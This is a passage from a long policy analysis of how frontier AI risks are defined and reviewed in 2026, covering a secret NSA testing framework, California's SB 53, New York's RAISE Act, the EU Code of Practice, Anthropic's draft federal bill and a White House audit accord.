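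Leaving out open models creates a large gap. China's Moonshot and Alibaba publish advanced open models and have little reason to seek Washington's favour. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) quotes a lobbyist on two of these models: "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen." The NSA can download and test such a model, but nobody can recall the copies if the result is alarming. An American developer of closed models could thus face a delay over an ability that attackers can already get for free. RANE's analysts worry that restrictions on American models will slow innovation and help Chinese companies win customers abroad.

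CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had still not published the framework on September 10. On September 29 the administration announced another executive order, on "super intelligence", and an accord with the industry. The vice president used the occasion to praise cooperation with AI companies over regulation, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on October 13, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), and no later release has been found.

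### A test that developers cannot see

There are good reasons to keep the benchmark itself secret. Developers could train their models on published test questions, on purpose or by accident, and the scores would mean little. The best questions might also involve real, unrepaired flaws. Publishing the threshold would tell hostile states roughly what level of attack the United States thinks it can withstand.

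But a developer cannot find mistakes in a test it isn't allowed to see. When Britain's AI Security Institute published its results for Mythos Preview, readers could see that the success rate was based on few attempts and that the simulated network had no active defenders. If the NSA ruled on similar evidence, a developer might not know how many attempts the model had made or what it was attacking. The order lets officials decide when it is "appropriate" to share their assessments.

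The NSA's record in cryptography gives some support to both sides. In the 1970s it influenced the design of the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher that banks and government offices came to use widely. Outsiders suspected the agency had planted a weakness in the cipher's internal tables. Around 1990 two Israeli researchers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published a powerful way of breaking ciphers and found that the tables resisted it unusually well. One of the IBM designers later confirmed his team had known of the attack in 1974 and had kept quiet at the NSA's request. The secret changes had made the cipher stronger, but the NSA had also pressed for a shorter key, which made the cipher easier to break by trying every possible key.

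In the second case, the NSA appears to have weakened security. In 2006 the US government's standards institute approved a random-number generator that the NSA had promoted. The next year, two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever chose its constants could have built in a back door. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 indicated that the NSA had done so, and the institute withdrew the generator. Outsiders had waited well over a decade to learn that the agency had helped them in the first case, and seven years for strong evidence that it had deceived them in the second. During those years, the public had no reliable way to tell whether the agency had acted in good faith.

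In *The Double Black Box* (2025), Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and former legal adviser at the National Security Council, describes how AI makes this worse. Agencies that operate in secret use AI systems whose reasoning is hard to follow, so voters cannot see what the agencies are doing, and officials may not be able to explain why a system did what it did. Deeks writes mostly about AI that the government uses, but the idea also applies to the NSA's benchmark. Few reviewers will get full access, and even those who do would find it hard to say why a model passed one hacking test and failed another.

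In an earlier article, *Secrecy Surrogates* (2020), Deeks asked who could check secret government activity on the public's behalf. Congressional committees and courts traditionally do this, and she added others such as technology companies, which often learn what the government is doing and may have reasons to object. OpenAI did so in June, when it told its customers that the government had asked for the limited launch. But companies are an unreliable check, because a developer that needs officials to approve its next model may prefer to keep its complaints private.

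The reply to worries about secrecy would usually be closed-door oversight by Congress, because members of the intelligence committees can see classified material. But in August Mark Warner, the vice chairman of the Senate's intelligence committee, was among those asking for basic information. He and four other Democrats wrote to the administration about what the Office of Sen. Warner (2026) called its "opaque standards". Their letter (Office of Sen. Schiff, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026) asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary, and called for a public framework in law.

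The reasons for keeping the benchmark secret do not apply to the framework. Trump's order classified only the benchmark, and rules about nondisclosure or the length of a review do not reveal flaws in anyone's network. Asked about this, the White House official told Axios that just because something is unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". That could be said of any government document, and it is a poor reason to withhold rules that companies must understand to volunteer.

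*Five questions the US government should answer*, from Tech Policy Press, proposes a sensible compromise in which officials could keep their detailed tests classified but publish a simpler screen, such as the amount of computing power used in training or a list of the abilities that trigger a review. Export rules for computer chips already work this way, with published performance limits. A screen based on computing power would sometimes be wrong, because a small, well-designed model can outperform a larger one, but developers would at least know early on whether to expect an NSA review. The *CAISI Letter* (2026), from the office of Republican Sen. Budd, asks that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which works alongside the NSA, be able to publish its research where possible.

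### One official sets the standard and applies it

On October 9 the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticised the order because, on its reading, the NSA's director both sets the standard and rules on whether each model meets it, and no outside expert is in a position to catch mistakes. The order's wording is less clear. It says the director makes "such a determination", which might mean only setting the threshold. But no other official has the job of ruling on individual models, so the federation's reading is the natural one.

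The federation proposes that the Pentagon bring in federally funded research and development centres to assess models against the government's standard. Universities and nonprofit organisations run these centres for the government. Examples include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. The centres already have secure buildings, staff with security clearances and contracts with the Pentagon. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The government already buys cloud services in a similar way, with independent assessors checking a product's security before an agency authorises it.

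The proposal would probably catch technical errors. If the NSA's team gave a model a faulty tool and concluded the model was harmless, a second team could find the fault. The extra step would take time, but the federation thinks the delay is manageable because the centres already exist.

The centres would be less help if the NSA chose a bad threshold or ignored good evidence. They would be independent of the AI companies but not of the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, sponsors several of the centres and would choose the assessors. A laboratory director whose budget comes mostly from the Pentagon has a reason not to embarrass it. Assessors would be in a stronger position to object if they also reported to Congress.

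The NSA also has an interest of its own in what it judges, because it attacks foreign networks as well as defending American ones. According to former officials, it knew of a serious flaw in Microsoft Windows for years and used it for spying instead of telling the company. Someone stole the NSA's tool for exploiting the flaw and published it in April 2017. A month later, the WannaCry attack used the tool to spread to more than 200,000 computers, disrupting hospitals across England.

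An AI model that is very good at finding flaws would be valuable to such an agency. The order lets the government use the model for up to 30 days before it goes to the trusted partners, who would use it to repair their software. The NSA could spend that time helping them or looking for flaws to keep secret. American officials do have a process for deciding when to disclose a flaw, and the new clearinghouse is supposed to speed up repairs. The order also calls for limits on how the government uses the models it receives, but those limits belong in the framework, so the public does not know what they are.

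### Which companies got to read the rules

The three companies that commented on the draft also make the models the government most wants to check. Their advice may have been useful, since they know how to move a model securely and how long a serious test takes. But commenting also gave them an early chance to shape the definition of a covered model and the length of the review. Officials told Axios they were talking to "many more" companies. Nvidia's staff attended the August meetings, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), but companies without an invitation did not know what the framework contained.

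*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that most open-source developers were not invited, and that a coalition of groups from the left and the right has called for the framework to be published. Semafor reported that some in the industry also worry that companies might not volunteer for a review they know nothing about. That would be a practical failure for the security agencies too, because a voluntary system covers only the models whose developers come forward.

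In the administration's defence, many smaller companies will probably never build a covered model. Axios' sources expected the framework to leave out developers of less advanced systems, and open models are exempt. A start-up with a customer-service chatbot would gain little from reading about high-security storage.

That defence is weaker for a company that is catching up. Suppose a start-up plans to spend $200 million training a closed model that may match the leaders in a year. Its investors will want to know whether the government is likely to delay the launch, and for how long. Google can answer that question from the text, but the start-up may have to guess. Companies that want to be trusted partners face a similar problem, because the order has no published criteria for choosing them. A regional bank left off the list would have to defend itself without the tools a larger competitor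 received.

The Federation of American Scientists suggests that the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish criteria based on what an organisation does. A company that keeps a power grid running, for example, might qualify regardless of its size or connections. The criteria would also help outside the United States, because the White House has not made clear whether foreign governments can be trusted partners.

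### Licensing without a statute

The Center for American Progress, on the left, and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, both call the voluntary system a de facto licensing regime. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), written on the day of the limited GPT-5.6 launch, likewise describes an involuntary preapproval system and argues that the events of June bore out that prediction.

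Their argument is about incentives, so it does not depend on finding a clause in the order that creates a licence. In June the Commerce Department shut down one company's main product. Two weeks later the government asked a rival, OpenAI, to limit a launch, and OpenAI agreed. A request carries more weight after a shutdown like that, so OpenAI's consent is weak evidence that it felt free to refuse. When the government later approved a broad release, the process looked much like a permit system.

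The order did not give the administration power to require permits. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that mandatory licensing would need a new act of Congress or an existing law that allows it, and that the order relies on no such law. It also argues that courts would quickly stop an attempt to impose licensing. But a court can rule only if someone sues, and a developer may not want to sue the people who decide whether to approve its next model.

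Export controls have a firmer legal basis. Congress gave the executive branch broad powers over exports in 2018 and exempted most decisions under that law from the usual kind of court review. The administration can therefore argue that it had legal authority to act in June. It is harder to say whether Congress meant those powers to cover a model's release to Americans, because the law is about what leaves the country.

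Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the government may sometimes need to stop a dangerous model. It concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. It mainly fears that officials could abuse a secret power. In one of its examples, an administration makes the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee, and nobody finds out. There is no evidence that this has happened, but the present system lacks published criteria, which would make such abuse much harder.

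The order could also be a first step towards a proper law. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that a mandatory system would need a government benchmark that shows when a model has become dangerous, and that Trump has ordered officials to build one. Congress could keep the benchmark and move the decision elsewhere. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of a bill to do something similar, told Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, that she wants oversight to sit in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned".

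### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

The government is also in court with one of the developers whose models it reviews. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut its products out of defence work. Both sides have serious arguments about who should have the last word on military use of a model. The Pentagon does not want a supplier to overrule lawful orders, while Anthropic objects to supplying a system for uses it considers dangerous.

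The courts have split. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

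This gives outsiders a reason to wonder whether the government treated Anthropic as it would have treated anyone else, although it doesn't show whether Mythos 5 was too dangerous to sell in June. Officials could have shown that the treatment was equal by pointing to a published rule they had followed, but they can't do that with a secret standard.

### An elected president and an unseen threshold

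The security agencies have a stronger claim to public consent than the companies, because Americans elect the president and the Senate confirms the most senior security officials. People in other countries, however, cannot vote in those elections. Congress has also not voted to let the executive approve new models, and in 2025 Americans were almost evenly divided on whether they trusted their government to regulate AI.

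Procedure is the main weakness. The order gives the developer no way to see the test or appeal, the public cannot read the framework, and the same official sets the threshold and probably applies it. Anthropic's system cards are more open, since they at least let critics such as Mowshowitz argue about the evidence for a verdict. The secrecy also weakens consent, because voters cannot punish a president for a badly chosen threshold if they do not know what it is.

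The results are hard to judge. In June the government acted within days, which may have given defenders useful time but may also have kept a safe product off the market. Officials could help outsiders judge them by publishing how many models they have tested, how many they have found to be covered and how long each review took, none of which would reveal a flaw in anyone's network.

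## The case for definitions in law and compulsory disclosure

Supporters of this approach argue that elected lawmakers should define in law which harms count as catastrophic, and that companies should have to publish how they judge whether a model could cause them. Anyone can read a statute, unlike a classified NSA benchmark, and a court decides what the statute means if a company and the government disagree.

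A company also cannot remove a category of risk from a statute. Anthropic's legal compliance framework, for example, covers cyberattacks and radiological and nuclear weapons, for which its main policy sets no thresholds. This shows that the law has affected which risks Anthropic lists, but it is weaker evidence that the company treats its models differently.

California, New York and the European Union all have laws of this kind. The laws remove different parts of companies' power to decide what counts as a catastrophic risk, but each leaves companies with some of it.

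### More than 50 people or $1 billion

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and convened a group of experts to advise on a new one. In September 2025 he signed the resulting bill, SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026. *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025), by the law firm Goodwin, described it as the first law of its kind in the country.

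The California Legislature, in *California SB 53* (2025), defined a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon
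- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition leaves out information that people could find in much the same form without an AI model. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage.

California's threshold of 50 people is far lower than the thousands in OpenAI's framework. The Tokyo subway attack killed 14 people and severely injured about 50 more, so a similar attack carried out with expert help from a model would probably count under California law.

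The definition is narrow in other respects. The words "single incident" exclude most slow harms, much as the company frameworks do. AI-assisted fraud that took $50 billion from 10 million people would be 50 times the limit, but a company's lawyers could argue that it was 10 million incidents. More strangely, the clause on cyberattacks covers attacks that a model carries out unsupervised, but not attacks by a criminal gang that closely directs the same model, even if the gang does more damage.

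SB 53 also does not specify how probable a catastrophe must be for the risk to count as "material". A company that estimated a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of 60 deaths would have to decide for itself whether that qualified. The legislature did not explain why it set the threshold at 50 people instead of 20 or 500.

New York uses the same definition almost word for word. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version on March 27, 2026. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026).

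### What companies must publish in California and New York

Most of the duties in both states apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each developer must publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, how it defines and assesses its capability thresholds. It must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days of making it.

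With each new model, the company must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and how much outside evaluators were involved. It can do this in a system card. The company may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security or public safety, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

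For models that a company uses only internally, California's Office of Emergency Services receives a confidential summary of the risks, normally every three months, and the public has no right to see it.

SB 53 also makes some promises enforceable. A company breaks the law if it fails to follow its own framework or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. Under the Seoul commitments, nobody could penalise a company for ignoring its framework. The law also protects employees who work on serious safety incidents if they report a danger or a violation.

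Legal definitions also reduce companies' power to interpret their own words. Under Anthropic's policy, its own officer decides whether giving a model to selected partners counts as deploying it publicly. SB 53 defines "deploy" to cover giving a model to any third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A judge would decide whether giving a model to a group of partners met that definition.

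The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is stricter than California's law in several details. California requires companies to describe how they "approach" thresholds, while New York requires them to describe "in detail" how they "handle" thresholds. Companies have 72 hours to report a serious incident in New York and 15 days in California. Large developers must also file an ownership statement before operating a frontier model in New York, and must pay for a new office that oversees the law.

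That office is part of New York's Department of Financial Services and can write rules, as Pozza and colleagues note. It might use those rules to require companies to explain their thresholds more fully. But it probably could not reject a threshold, because the act lets each developer define its own.

### Europe's wider list of risks

The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the European market. The impact can come from a model's reach, or from harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure.

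These duties began on August 2, 2025. Three weeks earlier, the European Commission published its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts had drafted to show companies how to comply. The Code is voluntary, but ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes it as the default way to demonstrate compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it and Meta refused. Meta must still obey the Act and demonstrate its compliance in some other way.

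Every signatory to the Code must assess four risks: CBRN weapons, cyberattack, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other risks. OpenAI therefore has to assess harmful manipulation, although its own framework leaves out persuasion.

The signatories decide how much of each risk is acceptable. They commit to "specifying systemic risk acceptance criteria" and then use those criteria to decide whether to go ahead with a model. The criteria include risk levels, which work much like capability thresholds because the company defines them mainly by what a model can do.

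Before putting a model on the market, a signatory to the code must give the EU's AI Office a report on how it identified and analysed the model's risks, as the law firm BCLP explains in *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The public may get only a summary. European officials therefore see more before a release than Californian officials do, but the public has a firmer right to information in California.

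The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, run its own tests on a model and fine the developer. If it finds a serious systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model in Europe.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Duties from August 2, 2025; enforcement from August 2, 2026 |
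| Harm covered | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | The same | Significant effects on health, safety, security, rights or society |
| Who sets the capability thresholds | The developer | The developer | The developer, with reasons given to the AI Office |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
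| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Power to restrict a model on safety grounds | None | None | Yes, in the European market |

For a company with $10 billion in yearly revenue, the highest European fine would be $300 million. California's maximum would be $1 million per violation, or 0.01% of the company's revenue. Late changes to SB 53 cut that maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis from the California Legislature.

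### The decisions left to the company

Judging a model involves five decisions, and the laws do most to settle the first, which is what harms count. For example, a company assessing whether its model could help someone make a nerve agent cannot tell California that it considers only attacks with thousands of victims.

On the second decision, the route to harm, SB 53 specifies that the model must give "expert-level assistance" with the weapon, but not what kind of attacker the company should imagine. The company still writes the threat model and designs the test. The EU Code contains much more guidance on both tasks, but signatories still do both themselves.

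The effect is clearest in the fourth decision, which is what result should trigger action. Suppose two companies run the same trial with chemistry graduates, and both find that a model doubles the number who produce a workable plan. The first has set its threshold at a doubling, so it must add safeguards before release. The second has set its threshold at a tenfold increase, so it releases the model as it is. Both have obeyed SB 53, provided they described their thresholds honestly and followed their frameworks. In Europe, the second company would have to justify its choice to the AI Office, which could object.

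Each company also makes the fifth decision, whether its model has crossed the threshold. California and New York require it to publish a summary of the result, and an attorney general can sue if the summary is misleading.

Legislators left so much to the companies partly because they were writing existing practice into law. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compared state bills up to June 2026 and found that the strictest had failed, while "more modest approaches that mirror industrial practice" had become law. The legislature noted in SB 53 that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry norm, but that not all of them reported enough.

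### Carnegie's study of California

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a November report for the Carnegie Endowment, examines how California should put SB 53 into practice. It presents the law as a way out of an "evidence dilemma", in which lawmakers may lock in rules that do not work if they act too early, or leave people exposed if they wait. SB 53 gets companies to produce evidence now, so that later laws can be better.

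The state trusts companies to design their own risk management, because they have much of the technical expertise, and in return public bodies check what the companies report. The researchers list choices California still has to make, including which companies to cover, how detailed a framework must be and how to sort incident reports. The level of detail matters most for thresholds. If a company can satisfy the law by writing that it looks for "significant uplift", readers will learn little about when it would act.

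Singer and colleagues call the law "a critical first step" and say it should not be the last. They want California to build its capacity to evaluate models, make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that could fully automate AI research.

SB 53 is weaker on checking companies' disclosures than on requiring them. The Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and confidential summaries, but the law gives it no power to test a model. In 2025 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected, in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, that enforcement would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the attorney general. From 2027 the state must review every year which models and developers the law covers, but the legislature did not order a similar review of what counts as catastrophic.

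The report also shows how few people work on these questions. One of its writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, another Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group OpenAI. The report discloses all three moves and says that these people did their work on it before moving.

### The bill Anthropic circulated

On October 16, 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic had been quietly showing members of Congress a draft federal bill. The company confirmed this the same day, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

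According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026), Anthropic's bill would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

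The draft uses the same two figures as California's SB 53, but the rest of the wording differs. According to Reuters's summary, the draft covers only biological weapons, while SB 53 also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. The draft is broader on cyberattack because it lacks SB 53's condition that the model act without human oversight. It also refers to an "imminent" risk instead of a "material" one.

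That last change could matter a lot. Suppose a model explains to a small group how to make a dangerous pathogen, and the group needs a year to buy equipment and practise. The risk is foreseeable and material on the day the model is released. But a judge might not call it imminent until the group was nearly ready, and by then blocking the model would achieve little.

Anthropic's draft would also use the definition to determine when the government may act, so a model whose risks fall outside it would stay on the market. California uses its definition to determine what a company must assess and report, so a broader one produces more information. A model that made nerve agents much easier to produce would pose a catastrophic risk under SB 53, but according to Reuters, that would not be grounds for blocking its release under the federal bill.

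The procedure would also be demanding. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) reports that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model, and the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to outside evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

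The draft would override state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and would stop states from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could never set its own standard for a safe model. If the definition proved wrong, only Congress could correct it.

### Whether a regulated company should write the definition

Critics accused the proposal of letting technology firms "dictate acceptable body counts", according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026). This is the weaker form of the complaint, because any limit on risk implies a number and this one came from a state legislature. It is also much stricter than the number OpenAI chose for itself.

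The complaint is stronger against the parts Anthropic did not take from California. The company would be subject to the blocking power, and it proposed both the word "imminent" and the rule against stronger state action. It had also taken a different position in June. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, the company said then that transparency alone was no longer enough and that Congress should override state law only with a federal law at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposal.

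In TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), Anthropic's spokesperson defended the draft as "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". A better defence is that the government shut down Anthropic's Fable 5 under an unpublished standard, so the company has good reason to want a judge involved. Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, reads the draft similarly but less sympathetically. He thinks Anthropic worries more about rules being enforced against it than about the government failing to enforce rules on everyone.

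However, the need for a judge is not a reason to require that the risk be imminent. Courts can review a decision quickly under a broader definition, and Congress could tell them to weigh the harm on both sides.

Congress can rewrite or ignore Anthropic's draft, just as the NRC could reject the nuclear industry's proposed limits. Hashim himself prefers parts of the draft to the main rival bill, including its provisions on company security and on models that escape containment. After the leak, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

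### Rival bills in Congress

The main rival began as the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released in June. It would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Allison Mollenkamp of CQ Roll Call. According to the legal research group LawAI, Trahan wrote that Claude Mythos's cyber abilities had persuaded her to support a bill.

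On July 23 Obernolte introduced the part about advanced models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, with five original cosponsors, including Trahan. The bill would give larger developers heavier duties, including risk frameworks, incident reports and independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill would also replace the state laws with a national standard. It had not become law when Anthropic's draft leaked in October. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

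Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were reportedly close to proposing their own bill until disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. Newsquawk's *US senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill* is thin evidence for this, since it is a one-line news item relaying unnamed sources in Punchbowl. If the report is right, a single developer was able to delay a bill about its own regulation.

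OpenAI has also made a proposal, which includes an outside evaluator with no power to block a release, as the Institute for Security and Technology notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The institute found that OpenAI had largely left policymakers to define thresholds, along with much else, so companies do not always try to keep control of the definitions.

### Publishing a threshold that nobody can reject

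A company in California could lawfully use a threshold that nearly every outside expert considers far too high, as long as it published the threshold, described it honestly and followed it. The attorney general can sue a company that misleads the public or breaks its own framework.

The duty to follow a framework may encourage companies to write weaker ones. A company that promises never to release a model that doubles an attacker's chance of success can be fined for doing so, while one that promises only to "consider" such a result can hardly violate its framework. A company can also change its framework before explaining why. It could raise a threshold on June 1, release a model on June 2 that would have crossed the old one, and publish its justification on June 30. The report it must publish with the model might reveal the change, but only if the summary is detailed enough.

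Still, disclosure rules have changed companies' behaviour before, even without limits on the behaviour itself. In 1986, after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, Congress required American factories to report how much of each listed toxic chemical they released. The law set no limit on the amounts. Newspapers ranked the worst polluters, some companies promised large cuts, and reported releases fell by nearly half in about a decade. Part of the fall came from changes in how factories counted releases, and other environmental laws contributed, so nobody knows exactly how much of it disclosure caused.

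Factories reported pounds of the same chemicals, so a journalist could compare one factory with another. AI companies report against thresholds they wrote themselves, using different tests and baselines. A state could make their reports comparable without setting the thresholds. For example, it could require every developer to report uplift for the same kind of attacker, measured against the same comparison group. The second company in the earlier example would then have to publish the same doubling as the first and explain why it had released the model without more safeguards.

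Publicity can lead a company to change its plans. Within four days of the leak of its draft AI safety bill, Anthropic promised revisions that nobody could force it to make (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). But Anthropic needed votes in Congress for the bill. Public criticism is likely to have less effect on a decision that a company can make alone, such as keeping a threshold, particularly when a change would delay a profitable model.

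The EU has gone furthest towards solving this problem, because the Commission can overrule a company's view of what risk is acceptable. But it needs access to a model to use that power well, and it spent much of 2026 asking Anthropic for access to Mythos.

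## The case for independent reviewers

The European Commission can overrule a company's threshold but has struggled to get access to the models, while in California a company can keep any threshold it is willing to publish. To address these problems, supporters of independent review would let companies keep proposing their own thresholds and verdicts, provided that qualified outside experts could examine the evidence and contest the result.

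Independent review of AI companies would resemble a financial audit. A firm's staff prepare its accounts because they know the business, and an outside auditor checks them before investors rely on them. Similarly, AI companies could keep the speed and expertise that their defenders value, and the public would not have to take their word about the risks. But financial auditors check accounts against standards that the firm did not write, while AI companies mostly write their own. The value of a review therefore depends largely on what the reviewer is supposed to check.

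### Three kinds of review

People who call for independent review of AI may have any of three jobs in mind:

- **Compliance review** checks whether a company followed its own policy.
- **Independent testing** measures afresh what the model can do.
- **Adequacy review** judges whether the policy is good enough.

In the trial with chemistry graduates, 5 of 50 succeeded without the model and 10 of 50 with it. Suppose the company's policy requires extra safeguards only if the model multiplies the number of successes by ten. A compliance reviewer would confirm that the trial took place and that the staff applied the rule correctly. An independent tester might repeat the trial with better prompts and get 20 successes instead of 10, an important finding that would still leave the model below the threshold. An adequacy reviewer would point out that ten times 5 is 50, so the model could reach the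 threshold only if every graduate who used it succeeded.

Only adequacy review covers the choice of threat categories. If the company had decided to track only pandemics, a compliance reviewer would have no chemical trial to check. A tester might run one anyway, but the company could accept the result and reply that its policy does not include chemical weapons.

SaferAI carried out an adequacy review when it graded twelve frameworks, and it needed only the published texts. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview independently, and METR, the nonprofit that compared the company policies, evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before its release. Compliance review is harder from outside because the reviewer has to see what a company's staff did as well as what the company published.

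### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Donald Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a two-page accord on "super intelligence", the president's new name for AI. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, gives its title as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four commitments for companies that train and deploy the most advanced models:

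1. Internal controls monitor each model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. The company should also make sure that its models do not break into other people's systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
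4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives the auditors' reports.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The signers accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

Under the accord, the external auditor mostly reviews compliance. The auditor checks whether the controls work, and the company decides what they must achieve. The accord narrows that choice a little, since a company that stopped monitoring chemical risks would break its promise. But a company could monitor those risks with a threshold as lax as the tenfold one and still keep its promise.

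The signers set no dates in September. The White House published the deadlines below on December 3, after a meeting with the government's AI task force (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
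| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check that the company is keeping its promises |

The deadline for hiring an auditor therefore falls a month before the deadline for the standards, which the companies will write themselves. As Stan notes, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company that signed a contract on December 30 for an audit in 2028 would have met the hiring deadline.

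The published commitments also don't define who qualifies as an auditor. The phrase "auditor or evaluator" could cover a firm that inspects security paperwork or a laboratory that tries to uncover a model's hidden abilities, and few organisations are good at both. Neither has a common standard to apply. The auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board, and the company does not promise to show the findings to the government or the public.

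Professional auditors were among the first to complain about the accord. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in it and asks who audits the auditors. Another auditor argues, in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), that a credible market protects careful auditors from competitors who do the work badly. Suppose one firm offers to spend ten weeks testing a company's controls for $2 million, and another offers to interview a few managers for $200,000. Either would satisfy the commitment to hire an auditor, and the cheaper one is less likely to find anything embarrassing. The two writers' point about price is a good one, even though both have an interest in the outcome, since Desai's firm sells accredited AI assessments and strict entry rules would help established firms.

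The accord also has supporters outside the industry. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls it "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation, but says it leaves other questions unanswered.

### A brokers' regulator for AI

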